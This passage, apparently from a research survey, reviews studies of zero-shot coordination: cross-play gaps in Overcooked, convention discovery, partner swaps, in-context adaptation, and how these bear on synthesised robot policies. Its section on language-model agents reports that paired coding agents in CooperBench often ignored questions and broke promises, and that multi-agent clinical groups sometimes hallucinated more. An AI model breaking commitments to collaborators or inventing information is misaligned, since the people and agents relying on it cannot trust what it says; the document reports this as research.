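| Starts left, switches if blocked | First try | Second try | First try | Never |
| Starts right, switches if blocked | Second try | First try | Never | First try |

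Each policy works perfectly with a copy of itself, so self-play would not reveal a problem. The two switching policies can pass both fixed ones, but they block each other forever because both switch sides after every attempt.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of failure with four agents that start in the middle of a 5×5 grid and have to reach four different goals. The goals can be assigned in 24 ways, and separate training runs may settle on different assignments. Agents trained in ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs.

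A policy can have a small gap between its self-play and cross-play scores because it does equally badly with everyone. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, Kang and colleagues found that one method scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play, while ordinary training scored 200 in self-play. The designer should therefore check the cross-play score itself and the lowest scores with individual partners, since an average can hide a partner with which the policy always fails.

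### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar states

A low cross-play score can have two causes. The policies may follow incompatible conventions, or the new partner may lead the policy into states that it never saw in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates the second cause with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, and Bob has to name the animal. Bob could always answer correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on a button.

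Bobs trained with a single Alice still failed with other Alices, because they had learned only the bulbs their own partner used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then examined Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, and which researchers often use to test coordination. They trained ten policies separately, and then another ten that started their practice games from a wider range of states. Both groups practised only with their own copies. In two of the five kitchens there was hardly any gap to explain. The other three gave these average scores:

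| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: other policies | Wider states: own copy | Wider states: other policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the failures, and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappears, but in Coordination Ring 71 of the gap's original 118 points remain. The wider range of starting states also came from games among the policies later used as test partners, so those partners were more familiar than true strangers would be.

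In some kitchens, their new version of the game shows the recipe to only one of the cooks. Policies trained in self-play developed private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, which meant nothing to other partners. In one of these kitchens, ordinary policies scored 164 when paired with copies of themselves and −12 when paired with others. A wider range of starting states barely changed the scores (165 and −16), so the problem in this kitchen was the private signalling convention.

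A designer can check a single failure in a similar way by saving the state in which the pair got stuck, putting the original partner back, and continuing from there. If the policy still fails, it probably can't handle that state. If it succeeds, the likely cause is a clash between the policy and the new partner's policy.

### Training for conventions a policy has not met

Kang and colleagues create varied training partners by penalising them for entering certain states. A partner that has to avoid one route finds another way to do the task. The main policy trains without the penalty, alongside a mixture of these partners and copies of itself. On the four-goal task, it scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play, while the best of the other five methods reached 236 in cross-play. It also scored highest in all five Overcooked kitchens in a test with 40 people. However, avoiding states changes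 both the partners' conventions and the situations they create, so the results don't show which change helped.

Partners may also be able to follow several conventions, some of which work better than others. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) first finds the conventions by grouping policies whose rows in the cross-play table are similar. It then trains a set of followers, each of which can adapt to only some of the conventions. The main policy trains with these followers and with partners that never adapt, so it learns to try a better convention before adopting the one its partner is using.

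On tasks where some conventions yield higher rewards than others, this raised rewards by 10–50% with independently built partners that could adapt and lowered them by up to 5% with those that couldn't. The loss comes from trying alternatives on a partner that won't change. In a repeated matching game, the new policy tried alternatives for three to six steps, while most other methods settled within three.

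The benefit was largest in a simulated manufacturing task, where policies trained by other methods often got stuck because each agent waited for the other to commit. With adaptive partners, when every convention had a different value, the new policy scored 54 and the next-best method scored 14. Fixed partners would never reveal this deadlock, so a test set should include adaptive ones.

Sriraman and colleagues also use the groups to correct an unbalanced set of partners. If 90 of 100 partners keep left, the average mostly measures how well a policy works with those 90. Choosing a convention first and then a partner within it gives each convention equal weight. When they did this in training, the reward on a balanced test set rose by up to 40%.

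### Replacing the partner in mid-task

A policy that infers how its partner behaves may keep relying on that inference after the partner changes. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a modified Overcooked. Its agent, TALENTS, sorts partners into types and gives each type a weight. After every action by the partner, TALENTS multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well that type predicted the action, then redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among all the types.

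The last step matters when the partner changes. Suppose there are two types, and each action is nine times as likely under the correct type as under the other. After 100 actions, an agent that never redistributes weight favours the first type by a factor of 9¹⁰⁰. If the partner then switches to the other type, the agent needs another 100 actions to return to equal weights. If it redistributes 1% of the weight at each step, the other type always keeps a weight of at least 0.005 and has the larger weight after three actions.

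When the partner changed halfway through an episode, the version without redistribution did not update and earned noticeably less in the second half. TALENTS also achieved higher team scores than two other methods in a study with 119 people. But with simulated partners in Forced Coordination, where each cook has a fixed role, TALENTS scored only 28, while a policy trained as a single best response to a varied set of partners scored 70. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that preparing for many kinds of partner is a disadvantage when the task requires one precise division of labour.

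An agent can also adapt through in-context learning, which means using its recent history as input without changing its learned parameters. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the best response to a partner from the last five episodes. They tested it with 10 to 15 unseen partners in each of five kitchens, for 50 episodes per partner. It scored 69 on average, compared with 56 for the next-best method. After a change of partner, it took one to six episodes (3.67 on average) to reach its normal score with the new one. It did worse when given more than five episodes of history, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information.

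Jing and colleagues found the opposite. They trained agents on games with 80 learned partners, then tested them with partners that follow hand-written rules. In kitchens used in training, two in-context methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, while a random agent averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, the two methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, below the random agent's 8.0. Their scores hardly improved over 100 episodes, and neither larger models nor longer histories changed this pattern.

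The choice of test partners may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues drew training and test partners from the same kind of generator, while Jing and colleagues deliberately used different kinds. But Jing and colleagues also report failures with unseen learned partners, so partner choice can't explain all of it. They also used a harder version of the game, with hidden recipes. Until somebody varies these factors separately, a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will adapt to partners unlike those in its training data.

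The random agent is a useful control because a capable partner can score well even when the policy being tested is useless. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable hand-written partners scored between 35 and 40 with a teammate that acted at random, compared with 40 with the trained agents.

### Language-model agents that do worse together than alone

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent adds a different feature to its own copy of the same program while exchanging messages with its partner. The benchmark then merges the two changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Agents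 often ignored questions, broke promises or misjudged what their partner was doing.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on 6×6 mazes. Two agents each saw about half the cells and had to agree on every move. As a control, a single agent received both half-maps, which separates the difficulty of combining information from that of cooperating. Across 100 runs per setting, nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as (row, column) and its copy used (column, row). The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are written the same way in both conventions, so the mismatch wasn't obvious at first.

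Davidson and colleagues also replaced one of the agents during the conversation. A single opening message from a strong model, o3, greatly improved the results of two weaker models because it established the coordinate system. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 came in, the less it helped. A swap test should therefore replace the partner at several points in the task.

Other studies have more mixed results. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) also finds that pairs do worse on tasks each model can solve alone, by an amount that depends on the task and the models' ability. But in *MECoBench* (2026), which uses tasks in simulated physical environments, most models benefited from an optional second agent. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), groups of agents beat a single agent in 23 of 36 comparisons, but the rate of hallucination (invented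 information) clearly fell in only four comparisons and clearly rose in eight. A test should therefore report each requirement separately, because a team may complete more tasks while breaking a safety rule more often.

The coding and maze experiments used models from 2025, so their success rates may not apply to newer models. Their single-agent controls are still worth copying. Without those controls, a 25% success rate could just mean that the tasks were hard.

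### Changing the environment

Separating the effects of partner and environment changes takes four sets of runs: neither changed, only the partner changed, only the environment changed, and both changed. Jing and colleagues tested new partners first and then new partners in new kitchens, but their main tests don't include familiar partners in new kitchens, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in performance in new kitchens was due to the kitchens alone.

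The combined runs matter because two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Suppose the delivery robot needs four seconds to get through the corridor, and its partner waits ten seconds before entering. A new floor surface slows the robot by three seconds, and a new partner waits only five seconds. The robot still gets through in time after either change alone, but with both it needs seven seconds and has only five.

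Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, tested environment changes on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. A language model wrote short Python controllers for the original game. Ahmed and colleagues then made eight changes to gravity, drag, the strength of each flap, the speed of the pipes and the size of the gaps.

Each controller was first run unchanged. All three survived the full 20,000 steps under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps. When a controller failed, its numerical constants were refitted using results from the changed game, while the program's structure stayed the same. This restored full survival in three of five failing cases and improved the other two. Refitting could not restore successful play when gravity was reversed, because that required a different program.

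A designer can run a similar test on a synthesised policy. If the unchanged policy fails, the designer corrects the probabilities in the model and solves it again. If the new policy fails too, the model's structure is probably wrong, for example because it leaves out a possible transition. Refitting a policy's constants directly would be quicker, but a model checker would have to verify the result because the old proof wouldn't cover it. The Flappy Bird experiment gives no evidence about new partners because the game has no second agent.

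### Which findings apply to synthesised policies

Incompatible conventions are the clearest case of a policy failing with an unfamiliar partner. In the one-lane corridor, for example, two solvers can choose different equilibria. Running the same solver twice on the same input usually gives the same policy, so pairing the results would only test self-play. Different solvers, separately written models or different estimates would give more varied partners. The designer could also forbid a state and solve again, an idea borrowed from Kang and colleagues.

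Unfamiliar states are less of a problem for a winning policy than for the Bobs that knew only some of the bulbs, because the policy has a correct response in every state that a permitted partner can bring about. Unfamiliar states become a problem again when a partner violates an assumption or an unmodelled robot appears.

A fixed synthesised policy has no estimate of its partner to update, so the failures after a swap matter mainly for adaptive policies. The method of Krishna and colleagues is an obvious candidate for a swap test because its monitors react more slowly the longer an assumption has held. In CooperBench, partners broke their promises, so if a delivery robot might meet a machine controlled by a language model, its designer shouldn't assume that the machine will do what it agreed to do.

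No published experiment appears to test formally synthesised policies from independent teams in cross-play, or with human or hand-written partners that their models don't cover. Krishna and colleagues used simulated partners that satisfy their theorem's conditions. Georgescu and colleagues tested a synthesised policy in a changed mine, but only after repairing its specification. Carr and colleagues came closest to cross-play when they combined the policies of two cars with different estimates, but the cars' models differed only in one probability.

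The cross-play experiment would be fairly easy to start. Several teams could each model the same corridor and synthesise a policy from their model. If the policies have finitely many states, a model checker could compute every entry of the table in a common reference model, without sampling error. The teams would then need real robots only to check the reference model's accuracy, starting with the pairs it predicts will fail.
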